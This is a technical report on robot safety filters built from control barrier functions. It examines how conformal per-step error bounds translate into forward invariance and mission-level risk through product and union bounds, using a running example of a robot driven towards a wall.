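# Forward invariance and long-run safety under per-step probabilistic error bounds

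## Background: safe sets, safety filters and conformal error bounds

A safety filter is a program that checks a robot's commands before they reach the motors and alters any that would take the robot out of a set of permitted states. It predicts where each command leads using a model of the robot's motion, and it leaves a margin for the model's error. If the error never exceeds the margin, the robot stays in the permitted set for as long as it runs. Engineers seldom know a margin that the error of a learned model can never exceed. From a batch of test runs, they can get an error bound that holds with a stated probability, say 99%, at each control step, and use it as the margin. A robot that updates its commands ten times a second takes 6,000 steps in ten minutes. How safe is a ten-minute mission if the error bound holds 99% of the time at each step?

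The answer depends a good deal on what the 99% is a percentage of, which depends on how the engineers obtained the figure. So the control theory behind the filter and the statistics behind the bound both matter.

### Safe sets and the barrier condition

The state of a system, written x, is the list of numbers that describes its present situation. For a wheeled robot these might be position, heading and speed. The input u is the command that the controller sends. Time runs in steps, and the true dynamics f turn the present state and input into the next state:

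x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

Engineers rarely know f, so they fit a learned model f̂ to recorded motion. The difference between f and f̂ is the model error. It may come from noise, from a model too simple for the robot (for instance, one that ignores wheel slip), or from conditions missing from the training data.

A barrier function h assigns a number to each state, and the safe set consists of the states with h(x) ≥ 0. The obvious choice of h is the distance to the nearest obstacle. A set is forward invariant if a system that starts in it stays in it at all later times. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) defines safety as forward invariance of the safe set, but considers only the sampling instants, so a robot that left the set and returned between two steps would still count as safe.

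Forward invariance is a statement about the whole future, which nobody can check before sending a command. The barrier condition puts a check on a single step in its place:

h(x(t+1)) ≥ γ h(x(t))

Here γ, the retention factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. If h is non-negative now, then γh is too, so h is non-negative at the next step and, by the same reasoning, at every later step. γ limits how fast the system may approach the boundary. With γ = 0.9, a robot one metre from a wall must still be at least 90 cm away after one step and at least 81 cm away after two, so it can keep getting closer without ever reaching the wall. With γ = 0 the robot may reach the wall in one step, and with γ = 1 it may not move closer at all.

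A function h that is zero on the boundary of the safe set is a barrier function only if every safe state has at least one input that satisfies the condition. Distance to the wall meets this requirement for a slow robot whose input sets its speed directly. It fails for a heavy vehicle, which can be a metre from the wall and moving too fast to stop in time, so h must then depend on speed as well as distance.

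### What a safety filter does

The robot's ordinary controller, which may know nothing about safety, proposes an input u_nom. The filter replaces it with the input u closest to u_nom among those that satisfy

h(f̂(x, u)) − q ≥ γ h(x)

The left side is the barrier value that the model predicts for the next step, minus a margin q that covers the model's error. If u_nom already satisfies the inequality, it is the closest admissible input and the filter leaves it unchanged. Cosner and colleagues write the same rule, without the margin, as minimising ‖u − u_nom‖² subject to the barrier condition.

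Suppose a robot is 50 cm from a wall, with γ = 0.9, a margin of 1 cm and ten steps a second. Its predicted distance after the next step must be at least 0.9 × 50 + 1 = 46 cm, so it can advance by at most 4 cm, which limits its speed to 0.4 m/s. The filter leaves a proposed speed of 0.3 m/s unchanged and reduces a proposed speed of 1 m/s to 0.4 m/s.

Close to the wall, the margin forces the robot to back away. At a distance of 5 cm, the predicted next distance must be at least 4.5 + 1 = 5.5 cm, whereas without the margin, standing still would always satisfy the condition. A filter with a margin therefore works only if the robot can retreat, and a larger margin requires it to retreat more often. If no input satisfies the inequality, designers can add a slack variable, which permits a small violation, and keep track of its effect on safety. Even when admissible inputs exist, finding the closest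 one can be hard, because in discrete time the set of admissible inputs need not be convex. Designers often assume that the next barrier value is a concave function of the input, which makes the set convex.

Safety then depends on q. In classical robust control, q comes from a known upper limit on the error. This limit has to allow for disturbances that almost never occur, so it may be so large that the robot hardly moves. Some kinds of noise have no upper limit. In a simple example from Cosner and colleagues, the next state equals the input plus a standard normal random number, and the safe set is the interval between −1 and 1. Even with the best input, which is always zero, the chance of leaving the set in a single step is at least 30%. When the error has no upper limit, or the limit is unknown, q can be estimated from data, but the estimate will sometimes be too small.

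### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses past errors to bound the next one, with a guarantee that requires no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives the standard account of the theory. The commonly used variant, split conformal prediction, fits the model on one set of data and measures its errors on another.

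1. Fit the model f̂ on one set of recorded data and then leave it alone.
2. In n further trials, compute for each trial a score that is large when the prediction was bad. The score here is the shortfall s: the predicted barrier value minus the value that the robot actually reached at the next step.
3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest.
4. Choose a miss rate α, the permitted probability that the error exceeds the margin at one step, and take as q the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest score. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

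With n = 999 and α = 0.01, the rule sets q to the 990th smallest score. Conformal prediction then guarantees that a new shortfall s satisfies s ≤ q with probability at least 1 − α.

The proof ranks the new score together with the n old ones. If nothing distinguishes the new trial from the old ones, the new score is equally likely to take any of the n+1 places. In the example there are 1,000 places, and the new score exceeds q only if it lands in the top ten, which has a probability of 1%. Ties between scores can only lower this probability. The proof assumes nothing about the accuracy of f̂, so the coverage guarantee holds for a poor model as well as for a good one. A poor model produces larger scores, which lead to a larger q and a more cautious robot.

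The rule uses n+1 because the new score is ranked along with the other n. With 100 scores, a new score falls at or below the 99th smallest 99 times in 101, or about 98% of the time, which is too low for a 99% bound. The conformal rule therefore takes the 100th smallest, which gives coverage of 100 in 101, just over 99%.

The rule gives a finite margin only if the index ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ is at most n, which means that α must be at least 1/(n+1). For smaller α, the index exceeds the length of the list and the margin is infinite by convention. The guarantee still holds but is useless, because no command can satisfy a filter with an infinite margin. *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (Hsu and Tsukamoto, 2025) states the same requirement as a minimum number of trials, (1−α)/α in the present notation, which is 99 for α = 0.01 and 9,999 for α = 0.0001.

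Different scores can be used, and the choice affects the safety margin. A common score is the size of the error in the predicted state, regardless of direction. To use a bound on this error in the barrier condition, one multiplies it by the greatest rate at which h can change with the state, as *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) does in its discrete-time condition. (CBF stands for control barrier function; CLF, control Lyapunov function, is the counterpart for stability.) The resulting margin also covers errors that carry the robot sideways or away from the obstacle, whereas the shortfall counts only errors that bring the robot nearer to the boundary than predicted. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) uses a similar one-sided score, the amount by which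 a learned safety value overestimates the safety actually achieved.

### Exchangeability, and what "marginal" means

The ranking argument assumes that the scores from the old and new trials are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same under every reordering. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Draws without replacement from a finite collection are also exchangeable, even though they are dependent. Drift breaks exchangeability. For example, if errors grow as the battery runs down, later scores tend to be larger and the ranking argument fails.

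This is a demanding assumption for a safety filter because the filter changes the data. The margin affects the robot's commands, the commands affect which states the robot visits, and the model's error depends on the states and the commands. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues construct a case in which this feedback makes the guarantee fail. They calibrate under a constant input that moves the system away from the boundary, so every calibration run is safe. They then add a filter that uses the calibrated margin. For suitable settings, the error exceeds the margin in every run, and every run leaves the safe set if it lasts long enough. The example is extreme because their model has the wrong sign for the effect of the input throughout the safe set, so the filter's corrections push the system in the wrong direction.

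Their simulation of a vehicle in a maze of 17 round obstacles perhaps gives a better idea of the size of the problem. The margin was meant to cover the error along a whole run in 90% of runs. A margin calibrated once and then kept covered it in 66.8% of runs, and one recalibrated after each round without correcting for the shift covered it in 87.2%. Every run with either margin still stayed in the safe set, so missing the coverage target does not necessarily make the system unsafe.

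One response is to keep adjusting the margin during operation. Adaptive conformal prediction updates the working miss rate after each step. A miss lowers the rate, which widens the next margin, and a covered step raises it slightly. *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method because control data arrive in sequence and depend on earlier decisions. The resulting guarantee is weaker, since it applies to coverage averaged over the long run and, unlike the ranking argument, not to any particular step.

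Even with perfect exchangeability, the 99% is marginal coverage, which is an average over the random draw of the calibration data and the new case. Coverage may be somewhat higher or lower for a particular calibration set or situation. For example, if a robot spends one step in eleven on wet floor, and its margin covers the error on 99.9% of dry steps but only 90% of wet ones, its overall coverage is still 99%.

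Some control theory assumes more than a split conformal margin guarantees. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (Mestres, Werner and colleagues, 2025) requires every safe state to have an input under which the barrier condition holds with at least a given probability. This must be true of each state separately, including states where the floor is wet.

Coverage also applies to a single new score. In *Safe-Ballbot* (2026), a design for a robot that balances on a ball and steers among moving obstacles, the conformal guarantee holds for each step of the prediction horizon separately. It does not describe the dependence between misses at different steps.

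Since 2025, several groups have added conformal margins to barrier filters. Hsu and Tsukamoto did this for continuous-time systems. Both Zhou and colleagues and *Computationally and Sample Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2025) add an adaptive margin to the discrete-time barrier condition. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) uses the adaptive method to set the threshold at which a learned filter switches from the ordinary controller to a safer one.

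These papers use different notation. In this report, γ is the retention factor and α is the miss rate. Cosner and colleagues and Mestres and colleagues write α for the retention factor. Zhou and colleagues also use α for the miss rate, but their retention factor is 1 − γ, so their γ of 0.1 is a γ of 0.9 here. Hsu and Tsukamoto write δ for the miss rate and use α for a function inside the barrier condition.

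### The running example: a robot pushed towards a wall

A robot moves beside a wall, and h is its distance to the wall in metres. The safe set is the near side of the wall, including contact at h = 0. The ordinary controller steers the robot towards the wall at every step, perhaps because its goal lies beyond. The robot takes 10 control steps a second and the mission lasts ten minutes, so the mission length is T = 6,000 steps. The engineers set the margin q by split conformal prediction with α = 0.01, using at least 99 calibration trials.

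Because the proposed input always points at the wall, the filter is active throughout: it lets the robot approach exactly as far as the condition permits and no further. The predicted distance at the next step is therefore γh(t) + q. The distance that the robot actually reaches is the predicted distance minus the shortfall s(t), which gives

h(t+1) = γ h(t) + q − s(t)

A shortfall smaller than q leaves the robot a little farther from the wall than the barrier condition requires. A negative shortfall means that the robot ended up farther from the wall than predicted. A step with s(t) > q is a miss, and the barrier condition fails at that step. In the earlier example with the robot at 50 cm, a shortfall of 1.5 cm against a margin of 1 cm puts the robot at 44.5 cm where the condition required 45. This is a miss, although the robot is still far from the wall. An exit is a step at which h falls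 below zero. A miss makes an exit possible but does not always cause one.

Calibration guarantees only that the probability of a miss at any single step is at most 1%, on average over calibration sets and situations. It doesn't limit how far a shortfall can exceed q or specify how misses at different steps depend on each other. A patch of slippery floor, for example, could easily produce several misses in a row. The engineers want to keep the probability of at least one exit in the 6,000 steps below some permitted level δ, the mission risk.

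## Why a bounded error gives safety for all time, and what one miss does

Suppose the engineers did have a margin q that no shortfall ever exceeds. The filter would then keep the robot on the near side of the wall for as long as it ran. To see why, take any step t at which the robot is safe. The filter picks an input for which the predicted barrier value minus q is at least γh(t). The barrier value that the robot reaches is the predicted value minus the shortfall s(t), so

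h(t+1) = predicted value − s(t) ≥ predicted value − q ≥ γ h(t)

The first inequality holds because s(t) ≤ q, and the second is the filter's constraint. The true system therefore satisfies the barrier condition, even though the filter computes only with the model. A robot that starts with h(0) ≥ 0 has h(1) ≥ γh(0), then h(2) ≥ γh(1) ≥ γ²h(0), and by induction

h(t) ≥ γ^t h(0) ≥ 0 for every t

Control theorists call h a robust control barrier function if every safe state has an input that satisfies the filter's constraint, margin included.

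The lower bound shrinks quickly. With γ = 0.9, a robot that starts 50 cm from the wall is certain to be at least 17 cm away after one second, but after six seconds the guaranteed distance is less than a millimetre. The bound never becomes negative, which is all that safety requires. The robot usually stays farther away, because most shortfalls are smaller than the margin. If every shortfall were zero, the distance in the running example would follow h(t+1) = γh(t) + q and settle at q/(1−γ), which is 10 cm for a margin of 1 cm.

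### The same result with an error norm

Most papers bound the size of the model error rather than the shortfall, and the same proof covers them. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give the proof in both discrete and continuous time. In discrete time, let r be the largest possible distance between the true next state and the predicted one, and L the greatest rate at which h can change with the state (its Lipschitz constant). The shortfall cannot exceed L r, so the induction above applies with q = L r. If h is the distance to a wall, L is 1. L must hold at every predicted state and every state within r of one, so a value that is correct only inside the safe set may be too small.

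In continuous time the gradient ∇h takes the place of L, and r bounds the error in the predicted velocity of the state:

∇h(x) · f̂(x, u) + λ h(x) ≥ ‖∇h(x)‖ r

Here λ is a positive rate that replaces the retention factor. An error of size at most r can lower the rate of change of h by at most ‖∇h(x)‖ r, so the true system satisfies dh/dt ≥ −λh. Then e^(λt) h(t) never decreases, so h(t) ≥ e^(−λt) h(0). For a robot with ten steps a second, γ = 0.9 corresponds to a λ of about 1.05 per second. The continuous-time proof also assumes that the safe set is closed and bounded and that the controller is continuous, which ensures that the motion is well defined throughout the run. It further assumes that the controller reacts at every instant, which no digital controller does.

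Classical robust control requires the error bound to hold at every state and every input, which is more than the proof needs. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues note that a bound on the errors along the robot's actual path is sufficient, since errors at states the robot never visits do not affect that path.

The weaker requirement is much easier to check against data, but a bound that holds along the paths of one controller may fail along the paths of another. If the bound holds everywhere, the feedback between margin, commands and errors described earlier is harmless, because the bound still holds wherever the filter sends the robot.

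### What the proof requires

The induction uses three facts: the shortfall is at most q at every step, the filter finds an admissible input at every step, and the robot starts in the safe set. Starting in the safe set is usually easy to arrange. Whether the filter can always find an admissible input depends on how fast the robot can retreat, because at the wall it has to back away by q in a single step. At ten steps a second, a margin of q = 1 cm requires a retreat speed of 0.1 m/s, and a margin of 6 cm requires 0.6 m/s.

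The argument does not depend on probabilities or mission length, so the guarantee is the same for ten steps as for ten million. The errors may be random, systematic or chosen by an adversary who knows the filter, provided that none exceeds the margin. Hsu and Tsukamoto state their safety theorem for a finite horizon because they calibrate their error bound on runs of a fixed duration.

### Safe until the first miss

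A conformal margin does not meet the first requirement, since some shortfalls will exceed it. However, the induction runs forward one step at a time, and what it has established by step t does not depend on anything that happens later. Let τ be the first step at which the shortfall exceeds q. Every step before τ is covered, so

h(t) ≥ γ^t h(0) ≥ 0 for every t up to and including τ

The robot is still safe at step τ, when the miss happens, and the earliest possible exit is at step τ+1. If the robot leaves the safe set during a mission of T steps, there must have been a miss at one of those steps. Therefore

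P(at least one exit in T steps) ≤ P(at least one miss in T steps)

This holds whatever the distribution of the errors and however strongly they depend on each other.

The probabilistic guarantees for conformal barrier filters rest on this inequality. Hsu and Tsukamoto, like Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, define the event that the error stays within the margin for the whole run. They use the deterministic argument to prove that the system is safe whenever this event occurs, so the probability of safety is at least the probability of the event. Mestres and colleagues apply the same reasoning one step at a time. If the state has been safe so far and the barrier condition holds at this step, the next state is safe too. The remaining step is to find the probability that no miss occurs, which depends on how misses at different steps are related.

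The inequality can be very loose, because it counts every miss as an exit. At a miss rate of 1%, a mission of 6,000 steps may contain 60 misses on average. If a miss doesn't cause an exit, the induction starts again from wherever the robot is and holds until the next miss. So the actual risk depends on how far each miss moves the robot and how much room it had.

### A single miss

Let Δ be the amount by which the shortfall exceeds the margin, so that s(t) = q + Δ. Repeating the calculation with this shortfall gives

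h(t+1) ≥ γ h(t) − Δ

The robot is certain to survive the miss if γh(t) ≥ Δ. If γ = 0.9, the margin is 1 cm and the shortfall is 6 cm, then Δ is 5 cm, and the robot is certain to survive from 5.6 cm or more from the wall. From 50 cm, the miss takes it to 40 cm. From 10 cm, where the robot settles if its shortfalls are zero, the miss takes it to 4 cm.

A second miss of the same size at the next step would put the robot 1.4 cm past the wall. If three steps with zero shortfall separate the two misses, the robot moves back out to 5.6 cm from the wall, and the second miss leaves it just short of contact. Slippery patches that cause several misses in a row are therefore more dangerous than the same number of misses spread over the mission.

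This recovery depends on the covered steps having shortfalls well below q, which the coverage guarantee does not promise. If the shortfall on a covered step is exactly q, the robot moves a tenth of the remaining distance to the wall. The induction guarantees only a distance of γ^t h(0), which after a few seconds is too small to absorb any serious miss. To show that a robot will survive a miss late in its mission, we also need to know something about its errors on covered steps.

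The effect of each miss also fades with time. If the filter keeps enforcing its constraint, a miss of size Δ lowers the bound on h by Δ at the next step, by γΔ at the one after, by γ²Δ after that, and so on. A 5 cm miss lowers the bound by 5 cm at first and by 1.7 cm a second later. Hsu and Tsukamoto derive a continuous-time bound that also covers errors larger than the margin, but it depends only on the largest error in the run, so a momentary spike lowers it as much as a permanent error of the same size. This doesn't weaken their theorem, because they use the bound only for runs in which no error exceeds the margin.

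### Repeated misses and input-to-state safety

Now suppose that misses can occur at any step, even at every step, but that none exceeds the margin by more than Δ. With the numbers above, a robot that starts 50 cm away and misses by 5 cm at every step has distances of 40, 31, 22.9, 15.6, 9.0 and 3.1 cm, and at the seventh step it is 2.2 cm past the wall. If misses continue, it goes deeper, but only up to a limit:

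h(t) ≥ −Δ/(1−γ) for every t

If h(t) is at least −Δ/(1−γ), then γh(t) − Δ is at least −γΔ/(1−γ) − Δ, which equals −Δ/(1−γ), so the next value is also at least −Δ/(1−γ). With γ = 0.9 and Δ = 0.05 m, this limit is 0.5 m beyond the boundary. The enlarged set h ≥ −0.5 is forward invariant even though the original safe set is not.

Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, developed this idea for continuous-time systems with disturbed inputs. They call a set input-to-state safe if a somewhat larger set is forward invariant, where the enlargement depends on the largest disturbance and shrinks to zero as the disturbance does. *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021) and *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) use essentially the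 same definition. Cosner and colleagues give a discrete-time version for random disturbances. If the barrier condition holds on average, and the next barrier value never falls more than Δ below its average, h stays above the same limit, −Δ/(1−γ).

With γ = 0.9, a 5 cm error at each step can take the robot up to half a metre outside the safe set. When the robot is outside, the filter requires it to recover only a tenth of its depth at each step, so the errors accumulate until a tenth of the depth equals the error. The limit would be 5 m at γ = 0.99 and 10 cm at γ = 0.5. A retention factor close to 1 makes the robot approach the boundary gently, but it also makes the return slow.

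A real robot cannot be half a metre inside a wall, of course. The result is useful only if the engineers put the boundary of the safe set half a metre in front of the wall, which means using h′ = h − Δ/(1−γ) as the barrier function. If we substitute h′ into the filter's constraint and simplify, we get

h(f̂(x, u)) − (q + Δ) ≥ γ h(x)

This is the original filter with its margin raised from q to q + Δ. A 50 cm buffer with a 1 cm margin gives the same commands as a 6 cm margin with no buffer. So input-to-state safety describes what happens when the margin is too small by a known amount, but it doesn't remove the need to know that amount.

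The result also requires the filter to work outside the safe set, so Kolathaya and Ames require the barrier condition to hold on an open region around the set. In their example, the function h equals −1 for every x below −1, rises smoothly through zero at x = 0 and levels off at x = 1. Far outside the safe set, h is flat and gives the filter no direction back. The result then covers only disturbances small enough to keep the state where h still has a slope.

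The limit Δ must hold outside the set as well, and a small disturbance does not always mean a small error in h. Kolathaya and Ames give the example

dx/dt = −x + x²u

with the safe set x ≤ 2. With u = 0 the state decays towards zero from any positive starting point, so the set is safe. If a constant disturbance of 1 enters through the input and the state starts at 2, x grows without limit, and it reaches infinity in about 0.7 time units. The disturbance is multiplied by x², so its effect gets larger the farther the state goes. Their remedy is to use the input u = −x², which pushes back harder as x grows. They then show that a disturbance of size at most d can take the state no farther than 2 + d²/4, or 2.25 for d = 1.

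A learned model's errors may be much larger outside the safe set, where engineers are likely to have recorded little data. Estimating Δ from safe runs therefore gives little information about the errors in the states where Δ is needed.

### Where worst-case bounds come from

An upper limit on the error can come from physics, such as the greatest slope of the floor or the tolerance on a motor, or from the smoothness of the system. If engineers know how fast the model error can change from one state to the next, they can measure the error on a grid of test points and bound it between them. For a model with six state and input variables in total, a grid with ten values of each has a million test points. The error's rate of change also depends on the true dynamics, which the engineers don't know.

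The most common way to choose an error bound is probably to take the largest error seen in testing and add a margin. Kolathaya and Ames describe this practice in earlier barrier-function experiments. In lane keeping, small sensing errors made vehicles cross the lane limits when the lanes were narrow, and delays in sensing and actuation caused flying robots to collide. The standard response was to add a buffer, but there was no theory for estimating how large it should be.

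Critics of worst-case bounds make two complaints. The first is that the bounds are conservative, and a test system from Cosner and colleagues shows how conservative they can be. At each step, the state is multiplied by 0.99 and a random disturbance between −1 and 1 is added. The worst-case limit is −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100, which the state would approach only if nearly every disturbance were close to −1 for several hundred steps. When the disturbances are independent and uniformly distributed, the state has a standard deviation of only about 4.

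In the running example, each extra centimetre of margin keeps the robot 10 cm farther from the wall, so raising the margin from 1 cm to 6 cm moves its settling distance from 10 cm to 60 cm. With walls on both sides, the filter must satisfy one constraint for each wall. Adding the two constraints shows that they are compatible only if the free space, meaning the width of the passage minus that of the robot, is at least 2q/(1−γ). A 1 cm margin requires 20 cm of free space, and a 6 cm margin requires 1.2 m, which is more than the width of an ordinary doorway. In a narrower passage no input is admissible, so the guarantee lapses because its second requirement fails, even though the error bound is correct.

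The second complaint is that nobody can confirm the bound for a learned model. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues observe that the bound depends on the system's operating conditions and is usually unknown, and that estimates from data tend to be too low. Mestres and colleagues also regard known deterministic bounds as uncommon in practice. I think this complaint is the more serious one, because an overcautious robot can be retuned, whereas an error bound that is too small goes unnoticed until a larger error occurs.

 

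Conformal prediction bounds how often a new shortfall will exceed the usual estimate of the worst case. If the engineers take the largest of 999 recorded shortfalls as their worst case, then by the ranking argument a new shortfall from the same conditions exceeds it with a probability of at most 1 in 1,000. Their worst case is therefore a conformal margin with a miss rate of at most 0.1%. Adding a safety factor lowers the rate by an amount that cannot be determined from the data.

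## From a per-step miss rate to a mission probability: product and union bounds

The robot in the running example is safe until its first miss, so the probability of at least one miss in 6,000 steps is an upper bound on the mission risk. The 1% miss rate can mean three different things, with very different consequences for the mission.

The strictest meaning of a 1% per-step miss rate is that the next step has a miss probability of at most 1% whatever state the robot is in and whatever has happened so far, even on a wet patch right after another miss. A weaker meaning is that each step has a miss probability of at most 1% on average over all the ways the mission could have gone. Split conformal prediction gives this marginal coverage under exchangeability. The weakest meaning is that about 1% of steps are misses over a long run. Adaptive conformal prediction guarantees this long-run frequency,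 which is not a probability.

### A rate that holds for every state and history

Under the strictest meaning, the mission probability follows from the chain rule of probability. The robot is safe for the whole mission if it is safe at step 1, then safe at step 2 given that it was safe at step 1, and so on:

P(safe for T steps) = P(safe at 1) × P(safe at 2 | safe up to 1) × … × P(safe at T | safe up to T−1)

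Take any one of these factors. A safe robot stays safe at the next step unless a miss occurs, and given everything that has happened, a miss has a probability of at most α. The factor is therefore at least 1 − α. Multiplying T such factors gives the product bound:

P(safe for T steps) ≥ (1 − α)^T

Mestres and colleagues prove this for the probabilistic control barrier function, their state-by-state version of the barrier condition. Their proof allows misses to be dependent, but it requires the disturbance at each step to be drawn independently from a fixed distribution. If one disturbance lasted for several steps, the past would carry information about the next step, and a probability that depends only on the present state would not determine that step's factor in the product.

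For a permitted mission risk δ, solving for α gives

α ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/T)

With α = 0.01, the product bound falls to one half after 69 steps, or 7 seconds. After 100 steps it is about 37%, and after 6,000 steps it is about 10^−26. To keep the mission risk at 1% over 6,000 steps, the engineers need an α of about 1.7 × 10^−6, or one miss in 600,000 steps. A split conformal margin at that rate needs about 600,000 calibration trials. Keeping the same risk over an eight-hour shift requires an α of 3.5 × 10^−8.

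A figure like 10^−26 suggests that the bound must be very loose, but it can be exact. Set γ = 0, so that the filter requires only that the predicted distance be at least q. The running example becomes

h(t+1) = q − s(t)

and the robot crosses the boundary exactly when s(t) > q, so every miss is an exit. If the shortfalls are independent and each exceeds q with a probability of exactly 1%, the robot survives T steps with a probability of exactly 0.99^T. The miss rate alone therefore cannot support a better bound.

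With γ = 0.9, the same miss rate can be almost harmless. Suppose that the shortfalls are independent and normally distributed around zero, and that the 1 cm margin is their 99% point, which makes their standard deviation 0.43 cm. The robot's distance from the wall then varies around 10 cm with a standard deviation of about 1 cm. The wall is therefore about ten standard deviations away, and the probability of an exit during the mission is about 10^−20. This result requires the errors to be independent and their distribution to stay normal far into the tail. The product bound uses neither assumption, whereas martingale bounds use some information about the size of the errors.

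### Faster control loops

The product bound falls with each step, so how fast it falls in seconds depends on the control rate. If the engineers raise the rate from 10 to 100 steps a second and recalibrate the margin to α = 0.01, the bound falls to one half after 0.7 seconds instead of 7. The ten-minute mission now has 60,000 steps, and keeping the mission risk to 1% requires an α of 1.7 × 10^−7.

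The robot has probably not become more dangerous, because each prediction covers a shorter time, so the errors are smaller and the filter can correct them sooner. But the conformal margin shrinks with the errors, so misses still occur on 1% of steps, and there are now ten times as many steps per second. A per-step miss rate is therefore of little use for judging the risk of a mission without the step length.

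A faster loop also makes the strict meaning of α harder to justify. At 100 steps a second, consecutive errors arise under nearly the same conditions, so a miss at one step makes a miss at the next much more likely. A miss rate that averages 1% may then be 50% or more right after a miss.

### Getting a rate for each state

To use the product bound, the engineers need a margin that works in every state. Mestres and colleagues derive several conditions that ensure such a margin from partial knowledge of the disturbance. One uses Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the probability that a random quantity with known variance falls far below its mean. In the running example, this condition requires the margin to exceed the average shortfall by √((1−α)/α) standard deviations.

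This condition holds for every distribution with the given mean and variance, so it requires a larger margin than a normal distribution does. For α = 0.01 it requires about 10 standard deviations, compared with 2.3 for a normal distribution. With a standard deviation of 0.43 cm, the margin is 4.3 cm instead of 1 cm. At the mission-level α of 1.7 × 10^−6, which is needed for a 99% safe mission, the margin is 2 cm for a normal distribution and 3.3 m under Cantelli's inequality. With the 3.3 m margin, the robot settles 33 m from the wall.

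When the moments are unknown but engineers have recorded disturbances, Mestres and colleagues offer two more conditions. One uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to be from the true mean. The other uses the scenario approach, which requires the input to satisfy the barrier condition for every recorded disturbance. The guarantees from both hold only with a certain confidence, since the recorded data may be unrepresentative.

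Mestres and colleagues tested these conditions in a simulation of a four-legged robot walking along a corridor, with a permitted miss rate of 10% per step and a mission of 20 steps. The product bound guarantees only a probability of 0.9^20, or about 12%, of staying in the corridor for the whole mission, so it allows up to 88% of runs to leave. For the conditions based on data, this bound holds with only 80% confidence. In 400 runs of each method, far fewer than 88% were unsafe. They attribute the gap partly to their limited knowledge of the distribution and partly to bounding each step separately instead of using the whole trajectory. Limited knowledge of the distribution can have a large effect. For a miss rate of 10%, the Cantelli condition requires a margin of three standard deviations, which a normal variable exceeds on one side only about 0.13% of the time.

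They also ran a hardware test on a Unitree GO2, a commercial four-legged robot. The robot had to cross a course 3 m long and 1 m wide at 1 m/s, over a sideways-sloping wooden ramp covered in slippery plates. The researchers collected disturbance data from 5,000 steps on the course and used the Hoeffding condition. The robot repeatedly slid out of the safe set both without a filter and with a filter that assumed no disturbance. With the Hoeffding filter, it succeeded in 4 of 5 runs. This is good evidence that modelling the disturbance helps, but five runs are too few to test a probability bound, because 4 successes in 5 are compatible with a true success rate from about 28% to over 99%.

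The abstract and introduction also list conformal prediction among the methods, and the notation section defines the conformal quantile. But in the version of the paper that contains the hardware test, none of the conditions in the body uses it. A remark on the Hoeffding condition points to one obstacle. The filter uses the recorded disturbances to choose its input, so the barrier values computed for that input from the same disturbances may not be independent. The ranking argument also requires these values to be exchangeable with the value that a new disturbance produces, and they may not be. Calibrating a fixed margin beforehand on separate trials, as in the running example, avoids this problem. But such a margin covers the error only on average over states, so the product bound does not follow from it.

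### A rate that holds on average at each step

If α is only an average, the factors in the chain rule are unknown. The robot may have reached its present state by a route that makes a miss much more likely than 1%. What remains is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, however they depend on each other. With T steps and a miss probability of at most α at each,

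P(safe for T steps) ≥ 1 − Tα

For α = 0.01, the right side reaches zero at 100 steps, so the guarantee is empty after ten seconds. For small risks, however, the union bound is almost as good as the product bound. A mission risk of 1% over 6,000 steps requires α = 1.667 × 10^−6 under the union bound and 1.675 × 10^−6 under the product bound. At such small rates, engineers lose almost nothing by assuming only the average miss rate.

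Bakhtiaridoust, Baumann and Deka (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction*, obtain a guarantee at every step, though only on average, by using an invariant measure, a distribution over states that the dynamics leave unchanged. If the starting state follows this distribution, so does the state at every later step. When the calibration data are independent draws from the same distribution, the error at any fixed step is exchangeable with the calibration errors, so coverage of 1 − α holds at that step.

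Errors at different steps of one run still depend on each other, so Bakhtiaridoust and colleagues prove only the union bound, 1 − min{1, kα}, for k steps together. They also bound how far repeated predictions can drift from the true path. If the model brings nearby states closer together at each step, the drift stays within a fixed limit over any horizon, but the guaranteed probability of staying within that limit still falls by α per step.

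Their systems have no control input. With a safety filter, the invariant measure would depend on the margin, and the engineers need that measure to calibrate the margin.

The union bound also sums over constraints. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to T steps and J barrier functions, so each margin needs a miss rate of δ/(TJ). A robot between two walls would need half the miss rate of a robot beside one wall. The paper describes the bound as correct but loose for typical episodes. It uses the measured errors to check per-step calibration. It does not claim certified coverage over an episode, because with 2,000 calibration points the bound is vacuous once TJ reaches 2,000.

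Grouping steps into blocks can slow the growth of the sum. For a driving system, *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the risk over n steps by α + np, where α is the probability that the conformal estimate of the driving conditions fails and p is the permitted failure rate of the clearance forecast at each step. Summing over the T/n blocks gives about αT/n + pT. Longer blocks reduce only the first term, and for a fixed n the total still grows in proportion to T.

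### How much dependence can matter

No argument can improve on the union bound without information about how the misses depend on each other. Let γ = 0 again, so that every miss is an exit, and suppose that one of the robot's wheels has a flat spot that touches the floor once every 100 steps and causes a miss each time. The wheel starts at a random angle, so each step has a 1% chance of a miss, but every 100 consecutive steps contain exactly one. The probability of no miss in T steps is therefore 1 − T/100 up to T = 100 and zero afterwards, which is exactly the minimum that the union bound guarantees.

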